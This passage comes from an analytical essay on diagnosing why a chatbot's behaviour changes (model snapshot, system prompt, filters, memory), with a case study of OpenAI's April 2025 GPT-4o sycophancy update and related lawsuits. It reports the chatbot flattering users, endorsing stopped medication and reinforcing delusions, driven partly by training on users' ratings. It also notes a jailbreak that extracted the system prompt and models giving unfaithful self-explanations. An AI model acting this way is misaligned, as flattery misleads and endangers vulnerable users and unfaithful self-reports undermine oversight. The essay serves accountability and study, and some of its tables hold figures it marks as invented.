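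Here g is the week in which the group got the release. Groups that already have the release make poor comparisons, as *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of AI's demand for electricity, points out. Suppose the update raises harmful agreement by 20 points in the first month and another 10 in the second. In July, a group that has just got the update rises by 20 points, while one that got it in June rises by 10. Comparing the two would give an effect of 10 points, half the true first-month effect.

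If a chatbot study measures change from a model's official release date, its "before" group could also include trial users who already had the new model. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examines an AI writing tool that the petition site Change.org introduced region by region, and measures change from the week before the company began A/B testing.

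The method estimates the combined effect of every change that reached only one group. If subscribers get a new model and extra personalisation on the same day, it cannot separate the effects of the two.

### When the user or the subject has changed

A chatbot can become more agreeable because its user starts discussing different topics. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

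Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so the sycophancy rate for all other subjects together was about 7%. If a user goes through a break-up and relationships rise from 10% to 60% of her requests for advice, these rates predict that the share of her conversations that are sycophantic will rise from about 9% to about 18%, even with the same model, the same policy and no stored memory.

How she talks to the chatbot may matter too. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where people pushed back against Claude and 9% of those where they did not. The company thinks it is harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure, especially when it has only one side of the story. But people may push back more on the kinds of question where Claude is already more sycophantic. Pushback was most common in conversations about relationships, at 21%.

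Sending the same messages on both dates rules out this explanation, because the user's new interests cannot affect a fixed list. If she has no earlier test, she can resend old messages from her chat history in new conversations with memory off. If the chatbot still argues with her about those messages, the subject or her stored memory is a more likely cause than a new model.

Anthropic also held the conversation fixed when it tested its newer models. It had each new model continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, which supports a difference between the models. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on invented relationship scenarios, but says it cannot tell how much this contributed, because many things change from one model to the next.

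### Asking the chatbot

Asking the chatbot why it changed is the quickest test and usually produces a reason, but that reason is weak evidence. When X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, users asked Grok why, and it gave at least three contradictory answers, according to Gizmodo. VICE quotes Musk's reply that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

A language model has no record of how an earlier snapshot behaved unless someone puts one in its input. It might find the provider's release notes through a web search, but then the notes are the evidence. A model may not even be able to identify itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models, when asked through the API what they were, nearly always named the right family, such as Claude, but never the exact model. The answer may be more reliable in an app, which can supply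 the model's name through its system prompt.

It is also doubtful that models can observe their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models whose answers had been biased by the prompt usually gave other reasons for them and did not mention the bias. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) examined an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal state while it was running and asked whether it noticed. Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes succeeded. Singh and colleagues added a condition that left the internal state alone and suggested an idea only through the wording of the prompt. The four open-weight models they tested often still reported interference, though Singh and colleagues could not test the original Claude models. A user who asks "Why have you been so cold since Tuesday?" likewise suggests to the chatbot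 that its behaviour has changed.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models predict their own temperature setting no better than that of other models. Even if models do have some self-knowledge, it covers only the current model, and explaining a change would also require information about the model it replaced.

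A user can test a chatbot's explanation for its changed behaviour by asking the same question from a new account. If a chatbot that has never spoken to her also explains why it turned cold on Tuesday, the explanation came from her question. Asking the chatbot to print its stored notes about her, as Willison did, is more useful because she can compare them with the memory page in her settings and test whether removing them changes the replies.

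## Records that would settle the cause

A user testing her chatbot usually cannot bring back an old model or system prompt, but the provider often could if it had recorded what went into each reply.

### What to store with each reply

Suppose the user writes, "I'm quitting my job tomorrow. Good idea, right?" and the chatbot tells her to go for it. The provider would need the conversation so far and seven other items to reconstruct that reply. The entries in the table are invented.

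| Item | Example entry | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | model-2026-05-12 | Which weights produced the reply |
| System prompt version | Prompt 41 | Which instructions the model received |
| Filter decision | Reply scored 0.12 against a threshold of 0.7; passed | Whether a filter blocked or replaced anything |
| Routing decision | Default model, no sign of distress | Whether a different model answered |
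| Trial group | Group B of test 118 | Whether she was in an A/B test or an early part of a rollout |
| Memory text | "User wants to leave her job. Likes encouragement." | What the model received about her |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.8 | How much the reply depended on chance |

The record should include the exact wording of the memory text, along with the instruction that introduces the notes, because Bensal and colleagues found that this instruction alone can make a model more sycophantic. The text also has to be saved for each reply, because two messages sent a minute apart may get different notes. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it seems likely to improve the answer.

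A single record can settle a dispute about the cause. When Character.AI's bots changed in June 2024, users blamed the filter, and the company said that some of them might have been given a test version. A record of trial groups would have shown whether each user was in the test.

Most of these items are short codes. If they total 200 bytes per reply and a user gets 30 replies a day, a year of them takes about 2.2 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photo. The memory text is longer, but a provider could store each version once and keep only its number with each reply.

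### Replaying a message

Replay means resending a recorded message to the system many times with one item restored to its earlier state. Suppose the provider has full records from March, when the chatbot still argued with the user, and from May, when it had stopped. An investigator sends the message about quitting 200 times under each of five settings and counts the replies that endorse the plan. These numbers are invented too.

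| Setting | Replies that endorse the plan |
|---|---|
| Everything as in May | 70% |
| May, with the March snapshot | 30% |
| May, with the March system prompt and filters | 69% |
| May, with the March memory text | 65% |
| Everything as in March | 28% |

With 200 replies per setting, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 9 percentage points, so it could explain the drops to 69% and 65%. The drop to 30% is far too large to be due to chance. The new snapshot caused nearly all of the change.

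Replay can also test all eight combinations of old and new model, policy and memory, whereas an outside investigator can usually observe only three. The comparison depends only on how often the behaviour occurs, so replay doesn't need to reproduce the original reply word for word, which small fluctuations in the computation would often prevent.

Long conversations are harder to replay, because the chatbot's earlier flattery also influences its next reply. The investigator could start again from the first message, but the user's later messages respond to replies the chatbot would no longer give. Another model would then have to play the user, as in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, and it might not behave as the real user did.

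Replay is impossible if the provider no longer has the model's weights, even if a label such as "model-2026-05-12" identifies the exact snapshot. A provider can withdraw a model from a product without deleting it. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-4o available to developers after removing it from ChatGPT. But once a provider has shut off all outside access, only the provider can run the test.

Memory can disappear sooner, because ChatGPT now rewrites it in the background. In March the system may have stored "User is thinking of leaving her job." By June it may have changed this to "User left her job in May 2026." If an investigator replays her March message about whether to quit with the June memory, the model also gets a note that she already has, and that alone will make the replies differ from those in March. Switching memory off and on again doesn't restore the old notes, since ChatGPT may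 then compile new ones from the chats that remain.

### What ChatGPT shows its users

OpenAI introduced "memory sources" in May 2026, along with GPT-5.5 Instant. Below a personalised reply, a user may find a button that lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files or emails that contributed to it. She can open many of these and correct or delete some of them. If the sources for a reply about quitting her job include an old chat in which she asked the bot to be more encouraging, that chat is a good candidate for the cause of the change.

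An empty list of sources is weak evidence that memory played no part in an answer. OpenAI warns that the sources "may not show every factor" behind an answer. VentureBeat describes them as context that the model reports, separate from a company's own logs of what its software retrieved. The sources and the logs could contradict each other. Malcolm Harkins, chief trust and security officer at the security company HiddenLayer, told VentureBeat that the feature was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own" for businesses.

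A shared link to a conversation also omits the sources, so a researcher or lawyer who opens it sees the reply without even the partial account the sources give of what shaped it.

The memory summary page, introduced with the new memory system in June 2026, summarizes what ChatGPT has stored. OpenAI says users can also tell ChatGPT there which topics to bring up and when. The summary omits details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. It is not the text the model received with any particular reply. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the original chat or file.

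Some users preferred the older list of separate memories. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one wrote that the list had served as "a lightweight configuration layer", meaning fixed instructions that the user controlled. A list is also easier for anyone investigating a change to compare across dates than a summary that ChatGPT rewrites. According to OpenAI's help page, users can return to the list where the option is available, and some plans and platforms offer a version history for saved memories. Of the features ChatGPT offers its users, that history is the closest to a record of earlier memory text.

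According to the same page, the memory-off test has a limit: a temporary chat may now use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before it starts. Even then, ChatGPT may use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations, so someone testing how her chatbot responds to messages about suicide can't be certain that the test excludes everything it holds about her.

Neither feature covers the snapshot, the system prompt, the filters or the trial group. Release notes provide some of this information, but they date a change for the product as a whole, so during a staggered rollout a user cannot learn from them which snapshot answered her on a given evening.

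### Access requests

Article 15 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company for a copy of their personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. Italy's regulator acted against Replika under the same law in 2023.

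Stored notes such as "User is estranged from her sister" easily fit this definition. The memory text inserted before a reply should too, if the provider kept it. The model version is less clear. A snapshot's name describes a product that millions of people share, but a log entry showing that this snapshot answered this user at 9.14 pm arguably relates to her. The regulation mentions neither chatbot memory nor model versions, so a company could dispute the point. A copy of her data would not include the old model's weights, so she could not run a replay from it.

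A request also returns only what the company still holds. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, and if a user turns off "Reference chat history", it schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. A user who notices in July that something changed in May may find that these records have already been deleted.

Only one request has surfaced in the American lawsuits over ChatGPT. It was made by Paul Hebert, who sued OpenAI in San Francisco in May 2026 over psychological harm. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports his claim that the company acknowledged the request within 43 seconds, then failed to fulfil it for more than four months. The report does not mention which law he relied on, and OpenAI had not commented publicly.

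### What courts can order

A lawsuit can give access to more records. In American federal courts, Rule 34 lets one side demand documents and electronically stored information from the other, including data compilations in any medium. Password Protected's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026), also published by Subject to Inquiry, notes that litigants increasingly use the rule to request prompts, outputs and conversation logs. The rule's wording is broad enough to cover a snapshot name or a stored memory text, though it names neither. State courts have their own rules.

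A company's duty to preserve evidence begins when the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and by then the chatbot's memory system may have rewritten its notes many times.

The largest disclosure of ChatGPT logs so far came from a copyright dispute. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, by default after 30 days. OpenAI objected, and the court later narrowed the order to particular data for a limited time, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). The news organisations suing OpenAI asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, then tried to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, according to Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). In January 2026, a judge confirmed that OpenAI must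 produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

The plaintiffs wanted to know what ChatGPT produces in general, and the anonymised sample suits that purpose. It would not help much in finding out why one person's companion changed, because that requires following the same account over months.

### Claims about memory and model in the ChatGPT cases

In February 2026, a San Francisco court brought together twelve lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm or death. These cases could force OpenAI to disclose how the model and its memory worked. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that plaintiffs present persistent memory as a design feature, partly to avoid Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for what others post. Plaintiffs who make this argument have a reason to ask for memory records.

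Allan Brooks, a business owner in Ontario, blames both model updates and stored memory. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi, and over the next three weeks, by his account, it convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory that could break encryption. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real. His lawyers claim in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) that "various model updates and design choices" had made ChatGPT increasingly affirming. They also claim that it used stored memories to keep him engaged, and that stored memory reinforces delusions.

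The dates are consistent with both explanations. OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering GPT-4o update by the end of April, before the conversations about pi began. Brooks's lawyers argue that the "purported rollback" did not protect him, which could be true if the restored snapshot was also too agreeable. The expanded memory that OpenAI introduced in April, at first only for paying users, stayed in place. Brooks bought a subscription within about a week of raising his theories. ChatGPT had suggested that he upgrade, which implies he was on the free plan until then. If so, his account may have gained the fuller memory as the conversations escalated. Comparing the memory text from before and after he subscribed would help to test this.

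The complaint contains little that could show whether a model update or stored memory caused any change. Its chat excerpts give the date and time to the second but omit the model snapshot and the memory text. An independent investigator ran OpenAI's classifiers on one of Brooks's conversations, which had more than 200 ChatGPT messages, and they flagged "unwavering agreement" in about 86% of those messages. This measures how agreeable ChatGPT was in that conversation. Showing a change would require scores from his earlier conversations, and explaining it would require replaying the chats.

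Brooks's lawyers also define ChatGPT's memory feature with a quotation about models reproducing their training data. Researchers call that memorisation, and it concerns the model's weights, not the memory feature. A request for records based on that definition could leave out the feature's notes about Brooks.

On its website, Tech Justice Law Project gives the simpler account that earlier versions caused no trouble and that the release of GPT-4o changed the chatbot's tone. But GPT-4o had been available for a year when Brooks's crisis began. The group's complaint for another plaintiff, Jacob Irwin, likewise describes two years of ordinary use before the chatbot "changed dramatically and without warning". Brooks's complaint quotes a reply in which OpenAI's support staff cited "a critical failure in the safeguards" rather than memory or the model.

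OpenAI made the model, the memory system and the safeguards, so it is the defendant under all three explanations and plaintiffs don't have to choose between them.

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, argues that a policy change made ChatGPT more dangerous. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI requested memorial attendee list in ChatGPT suicide lawsuit*, they say his use rose from dozens of chats a day in January, 1.6% of them with self-harm content, to 300 a day in April, 17% of them with such content. OpenAI argues in court that a full reading of his chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that he had shown risk factors for years and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

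The family's figures could reflect a more permissive chatbot, a boy whose condition was getting worse, or both. Replaying his January messages under the April policy could help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI (2025) says it gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public may never learn what they contain.

Even the chat logs can be hard to get. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. According to Dataconomy's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (2025), her estate claims that OpenAI refuses to hand over the full logs and cites a separate confidentiality agreement. In April 2026 a federal judge let a parallel suit by Soelberg's own estate continue. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*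 quotes the judge describing the question as whether the model encourages delusions in a way that caused the deaths. A court could answer that without determining whether the behaviour came from the model's weights or from stored memory.

### California's companion-chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It does not require operators to keep conversations, or to record what the chatbot remembers, which model answers, or when the memory or model changes.

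From July 2027, operators must report three things to the state each year: how often they referred users to crisis services, how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and how they prevent harmful replies about suicide. The report may not include anything else, including personal information. A sudden rise in referrals might be a sign of a new policy or model, but an annual total would not show when the change happened. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular outside audits with a published summary, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law dropped this requirement.

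The law does let injured users sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. They could demand evidence as in any other suit, so the law may indirectly give them access to records of model versions and stored memory, if the operator kept them.

### The privacy cost

People tell companion chatbots about affairs, illnesses and thoughts of suicide. Keeping every conversation in case someone later needs to explain a change would expose all users for the benefit of a few. OpenAI argued in its objection to the preservation order in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that the court had ignored users' privacy decisions. OpenAI also had an interest in not producing the logs, but a user who deletes a chat does expect it to disappear.

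People other than judges can also read stored conversations. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action claiming that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Brooks, by contrast, reported his experience to OpenAI and offered his full transcripts because he feared for other users. ChatGPT had told him that his conversation was "logged in full and marked for human review", but OpenAI later confirmed that users cannot trigger such a review through the chatbot.

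Providers could avoid much of the conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy by treating each type of record differently. A snapshot name, prompt version or temperature setting reveals almost nothing about a user, so providers could keep these for years. Records of filter and routing decisions need more care, since a code that means "acute distress" is in effect health information. Conversations and memory text contain the most intimate information.

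A provider could give the user a dated copy of her memory text each time it changes and keep only a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, which would no longer match if anyone altered a word. If she later wanted an explanation, she could hand over her copy and the provider could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that it was genuine. She would decide whether anyone else read the text. But people in the middle of a delusion may not think to save anything, and if she lost her copy, nobody could replay her conversations with the memory text the chatbot had at the time.

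## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In the last week of April 2025, ChatGPT began to praise almost anything its users wrote. OpenAI had just updated GPT-4o, the model most of them were using, and it withdrew the update within days. It had also expanded ChatGPT's memory two weeks earlier, and it rewrote the system prompt the night before the rollback began. The model update, stored memory and product policy were therefore all possible explanations for changes in the chatbot's behaviour.

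### The sequence of changes

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Began to let ChatGPT draw on all past chats, for some paying users | Stored memory |
| 24 to 25 April | Released an update to GPT-4o | Weights |
| 27 April, late evening | Rewrote the system prompt to curb the flattery | Instructions |
| 28 to 29 April | Restored the previous version of GPT-4o, over about 24 hours | Weights |
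| 29 April | Published a short explanation | Nothing |
| 2 May | Published a longer one | Nothing |

The entry for 25 April in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mentions better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. It gave users no reason to expect flattery. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the new version's personality but admitted that it still "glazes too much", according to The Decoder. Glazing is slang for flattery, and "still" suggests that the earlier version also flattered users, though less.

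On 30 April, the day after the rollback, OpenAI also retired the older GPT-4 from ChatGPT and replaced it with GPT-4o. Anyone who had stayed with GPT-4 would have noticed GPT-4o's different manner and could have concluded that the rollback had made things worse.

### What ChatGPT told people

Most of the flattery was merely embarrassing. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes asking ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline. It called her material "absolutely pivotal" and praised her "great instincts". She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her an idea was second-rate.

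Some replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user said that after an hour of conversation, GPT-4o began insisting that the user was a messenger from God. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

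Such examples show how bad the replies could get, but not how common such replies were, because people share the most shocking ones. In the second case, an hour of earlier replies may also have made the model's replies more extreme.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* gives one rough sign that the update affected many people at once. It quotes the AI researcher Connor Leahy, who said that the number of "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" sent to him rose at least tenfold when the update arrived. He called this purely anecdotal. The same article cites a Rolling Stone report on delusions that ChatGPT had been reinforcing for some time, so the April update cannot explain every such case.

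### The evidence against the model

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user might enjoy hearing that her business plan is brilliant and regret relying on that praise six months later, but her rating that day would reflect only the enjoyment. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called this explanation "relatively thin".

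In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used users' ratings.

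Changes that looked beneficial in separate tests could produce flattery together, even if their effects simply added up. For example, if the old training scored a candid answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cut that lead by 0.04, any one change would leave the candid answer ahead by 0.06, and each separate test would look fine. All three together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, and training would start to favour it.

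It is less clear what was new about the ratings. The first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how OpenAI normally shapes its models, while the second says it was added in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time the company had used the ratings as a reward. It may have used them more indirectly before. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and has not published how much weight it gave the ratings or a comparison of models trained with and without them.

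The checks before launch were poorly suited to finding the problem because they relied partly on users' ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training the model. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new model.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although sycophancy goes against its Model Spec. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

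The testers noticed something odd in the candidate model before its general release, which suggests that the oddness came with the model. This evidence would be stronger if they had complained specifically of flattery.

### The line about the user's "vibe"

Outside observers first suspected the system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had tricked ChatGPT into revealing its hidden instructions before and after OpenAI changed them on the Sunday night. Willison (2025) published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

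The old line seemed an obvious cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, appeared to confirm this when he wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found a fix. Goldman reported the comparison on 1 May as a possible explanation but warned that the problem probably went deeper than a few words.

Willison later added a correction. OpenAI had said that the "vibe" line was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a temporary measure while the company restored the old model.

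Even without the correction, the comparison could not have identified the cause, because it covered only the prompts from just before and just after the Sunday-night fix. Those prompts show how OpenAI responded to the problem. Testing whether the prompt started it would require comparing the prompt from 23 April, before the update, with the one from 26 April. If both contained the "vibe" line, that line alone cannot explain why the flattery increased between those dates.

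The instruction to match the user's tone may still have made matters worse, because it could have had little effect on the old model but a large one on a model that training had made more sycophantic. Another line may also have changed on launch day. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* notes that OpenAI's account leaves this possibility open, and McLaughlin's remark would be consistent with it.

Three months later, Georgetown Law was still repeating the first explanation. It quoted McLaughlin's remark in its account of how the model became sycophantic, without mentioning that OpenAI had since rejected the theory about the "vibe" line.

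### Who had the new memory

Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* (2025) reported that the memory upgrade of 10 April reached only some users. Free users kept the older saved memories feature, and subscribers in much of Europe had to wait.

| Type of account | Chat-history memory in late April 2025 | When OpenAI offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Plus or Pro, outside the European countries below | Yes, unless the user had turned it off | From 10 April |
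| Plus or Pro in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein | No | From 8 May, off by default |
| Free | No | From 3 June; users in those European countries had to turn it on |

Outsiders had an unusually good opportunity for a difference-in-differences comparison, because subscribers in Germany and the United States paid for the same product and got the same update, but only the Americans had chat-history memory. If that memory amplified the new model's flattery, replies should have worsened more in the United States. Free users would make a poorer comparison, because a smaller model takes over when they reach their limit on GPT-4o.

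No dated reports from free users, Europeans or people with memory switched off are good enough to separate the effect of the update from that of the new memory. Public complaints seldom mention the user's plan, location or memory setting. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted ChatGPT as saying "You are divine and chosen" but gave neither a subscription plan nor a memory setting. A single flattering reply to someone without the new memory, such as a free user in Berlin, would show that flattery could occur without it, but not whether the memory made flattery more common.

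The timing counts against memory as the main cause. Complaints surged on social media in the week of the model update. If the memory upgrade alone had caused the flattery, complaints should have grown from 10 April, come mostly from users outside Europe and continued after the rollback. OpenAI also left the memory feature in place when it withdrew the model, and extended it to European subscribers nine days after the rollback. The company probably would not have done so if its data had implicated the feature.

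OpenAI reported that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Willison, commenting on OpenAI's longer account, wrote that he had been very suspicious of the new memory feature and that it might have played a part, "though not definitively". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* predicted that memory would make flattery more effective, because it gives the model information about which answers a particular user would find flattering. The later experiment by Jain and colleagues cannot show whether memory contributed, because they did not test GPT-4o.

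OpenAI's statement is also consistent with memory having a large effect on a few people. If memory raised the rate of harmful agreement from 10% to 50% for one user in a hundred and did nothing for the rest, the overall rate would rise from 10% to only 10.4%. The company could truthfully report no broad increase even if ChatGPT behaved very differently for someone who had confided in it for a year.

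The model and the memory were not independent either. OpenAI had designed the update to make better use of memory, and according to the release notes it also influenced when GPT-4o saved memories. This could have affected free users too, since saved memories were available to them. For example, a user's chatbot might endorse risky plans in 20% of replies under the old model and 40% under the new one, falling to 30% with memory off. Switching memory off removes half of the increase, but the update still caused that half if the new model had saved notes that the old one would not have saved.

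### The rollback as a test

Restoring the old weights comes close to the test of a cause used earlier, but the instructions had changed as well. Write P₁ for the system prompt in force when the flattery appeared and P₂ for the one that replaced it on Sunday night. The ideal test would have examined

B(W₀, P₁, M₁)

that is, the old weights with the prompt and memory of the incident. If OpenAI kept the new prompt after the rollback, users got

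B(W₀, P₂, M₁)

instead. The company had written P₂ to reduce flattery, so P₂ could account for part of the improvement.

The incident nevertheless produced all four combinations of model and prompt, one after another.

| Period | Model | System prompt | Invented rate of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Old | Old | 20% |
| 25 April to late on 27 April | New | Old | 60% |
| Late on 27 April until the rollback | New | Changed | 35% |
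| After 29 April | Old | Changed, if OpenAI kept it | 15% |

With these rates, someone who compared Saturday with the following Wednesday would see a drop of 45 percentage points and probably credit the rollback. But the new prompt would have produced 25 points of that drop before the rollback began. The new weights would still have caused the whole original increase, from 20% to 60%, so the new prompt would have reduced a problem that the old prompt had not caused.

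Separating the two would have taken only about 70 replies to a fixed set of messages in each period, which would have given at least an 80% chance of detecting each of the two drops. But the third period lasted less than two days, and few people knew that the prompt had changed. No public measurements cover all four periods. The table assumes that OpenAI did not change the prompt when it released the update, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

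Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reports that the April update was available only in ChatGPT at launch, so outsiders could not use the API to run the faulty model without the app's own instructions. OpenAI had made its previous GPT-4o update, of 27 March, available to developers, so outsiders could test what was probably the restored version without ChatGPT's prompt or memory.

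OpenAI's actions give some indirect evidence. The prompt change was meant to remove "much of the negative impact", but the company still went ahead with a full rollback the next day. Its staff could see usage data and test both models internally, and they evidently did not think new instructions were enough.

### ChatGPT after the rollback

CNN (2025) asked the restored version of ChatGPT whether it thought the reporter was a god. It offered to explore the idea as a metaphor but said there was no evidence that any human was literally a deity. The reply was sensible, but it is not evidence of an improvement because the report does not include the faulty version's answer to the same question.

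Tangermann's *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job* describes a Reddit user who proposed a business matching spare lids with people who owned the right jars. ChatGPT told him not to quit his job, and when he claimed to have resigned already, it urged him to ask for the job back. But when Tangermann's publication, Futurism, proposed a service that peels other people's oranges, ChatGPT responded enthusiastically. Told that the writer had quit to pursue the idea, it replied, "Wow, you went all in — respect!" In response to a plan for people to post the contents of their piggy banks to a central office, ChatGPT warned about postage costs and money-laundering law.

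A few conversations like these cannot establish how often the model was sycophantic, but they show that the restored model could still endorse a foolish decision and that two users might form opposite impressions of whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, examined the question more systematically on 8 May in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025). He asked what a sycophancy test would have shown before the launch and whether the problem had really gone away. He concluded that ChatGPT's sycophancy problems were "far from fixed" and that OpenAI "might have even over-corrected". Tangermann quotes these conclusions without the figures behind them, so the quotations don't show how large a problem Adler found.

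Over-correction means that a chatbot disagrees because the user has expressed a view. One can measure it by asking the same question twice, with the user favouring option A the first time and option B the second:

shift = p(chatbot picks A, user favours A) − p(chatbot picks A, user favours B)

If the chatbot picks A 80% of the time when the user favours A and 25% of the time when she favours B, the shift is 55 points, which is sycophancy. If the figures are 35% and 60%, the shift is −25 points, and the chatbot is being contrary. For factual questions, the target is zero, because the Model Spec says the facts in an answer should not depend on the user's stance.

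Adler's conclusions could both be true. A chatbot might have a shift of +40 points on business plans and −40 on questions of taste. These would average to zero, so the chatbot would look fixed if judged by a single overall score.

Before the rollback, he had also warned Goldman that a model told not to be sycophantic might learn only to avoid it "when it'll be obvious". Asking ChatGPT whether the user is a god would not detect the less obvious flattery. Sanmi Koyejo, who studies trustworthy AI at Stanford, told her that a full solution would probably require companies to change how they develop and train models.

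Adler's findings, if correct, are about the earlier version of GPT-4o and its new instructions, and they don't weaken the case that the April update made the flattery worse. The restored model could have been sycophantic all along, as Altman's remark about glazing suggests, and the update could have made it more so. The possible over-correction might come from giving the older model an instruction that OpenAI had written for a more flattering one. Testing this would require running the restored model with both prompts.

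### What OpenAI promised to change

On 29 April, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to train its models explicitly against sycophancy and to let people choose among several default personalities. It later added such presets, including a "warm and laid-back" one called Listener. Picking a warmer personality changes the chatbot's instructions, so the user's choice of preset is another possible cause to check when the chatbot's manner changes.

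On 2 May, OpenAI promised changes to its launch process. It would test for sycophancy, let some volunteers try new models early, and treat personality or reliability problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* welcomes the change but notes that OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. It quotes the technology executive Emmett Shear, who argued that training on users' reactions would inevitably lead to similar failures.

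Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's promise to announce every update along with its known limitations. On 12 May 2025, OpenAI announced a small change to GPT-4o's system instructions about when to generate images. But its notes on the February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant and the May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant describe improvements in the models' style without listing any known weaknesses in their behaviour. A user who found her companion colder after either update could have looked up the date of the update, but would have found no warning of possible problems in the notes.

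The other promises are harder to verify. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. It also asked how the company had told affected users that the replies they had been getting could reinforce negative emotions.

### How strong the case is for each cause

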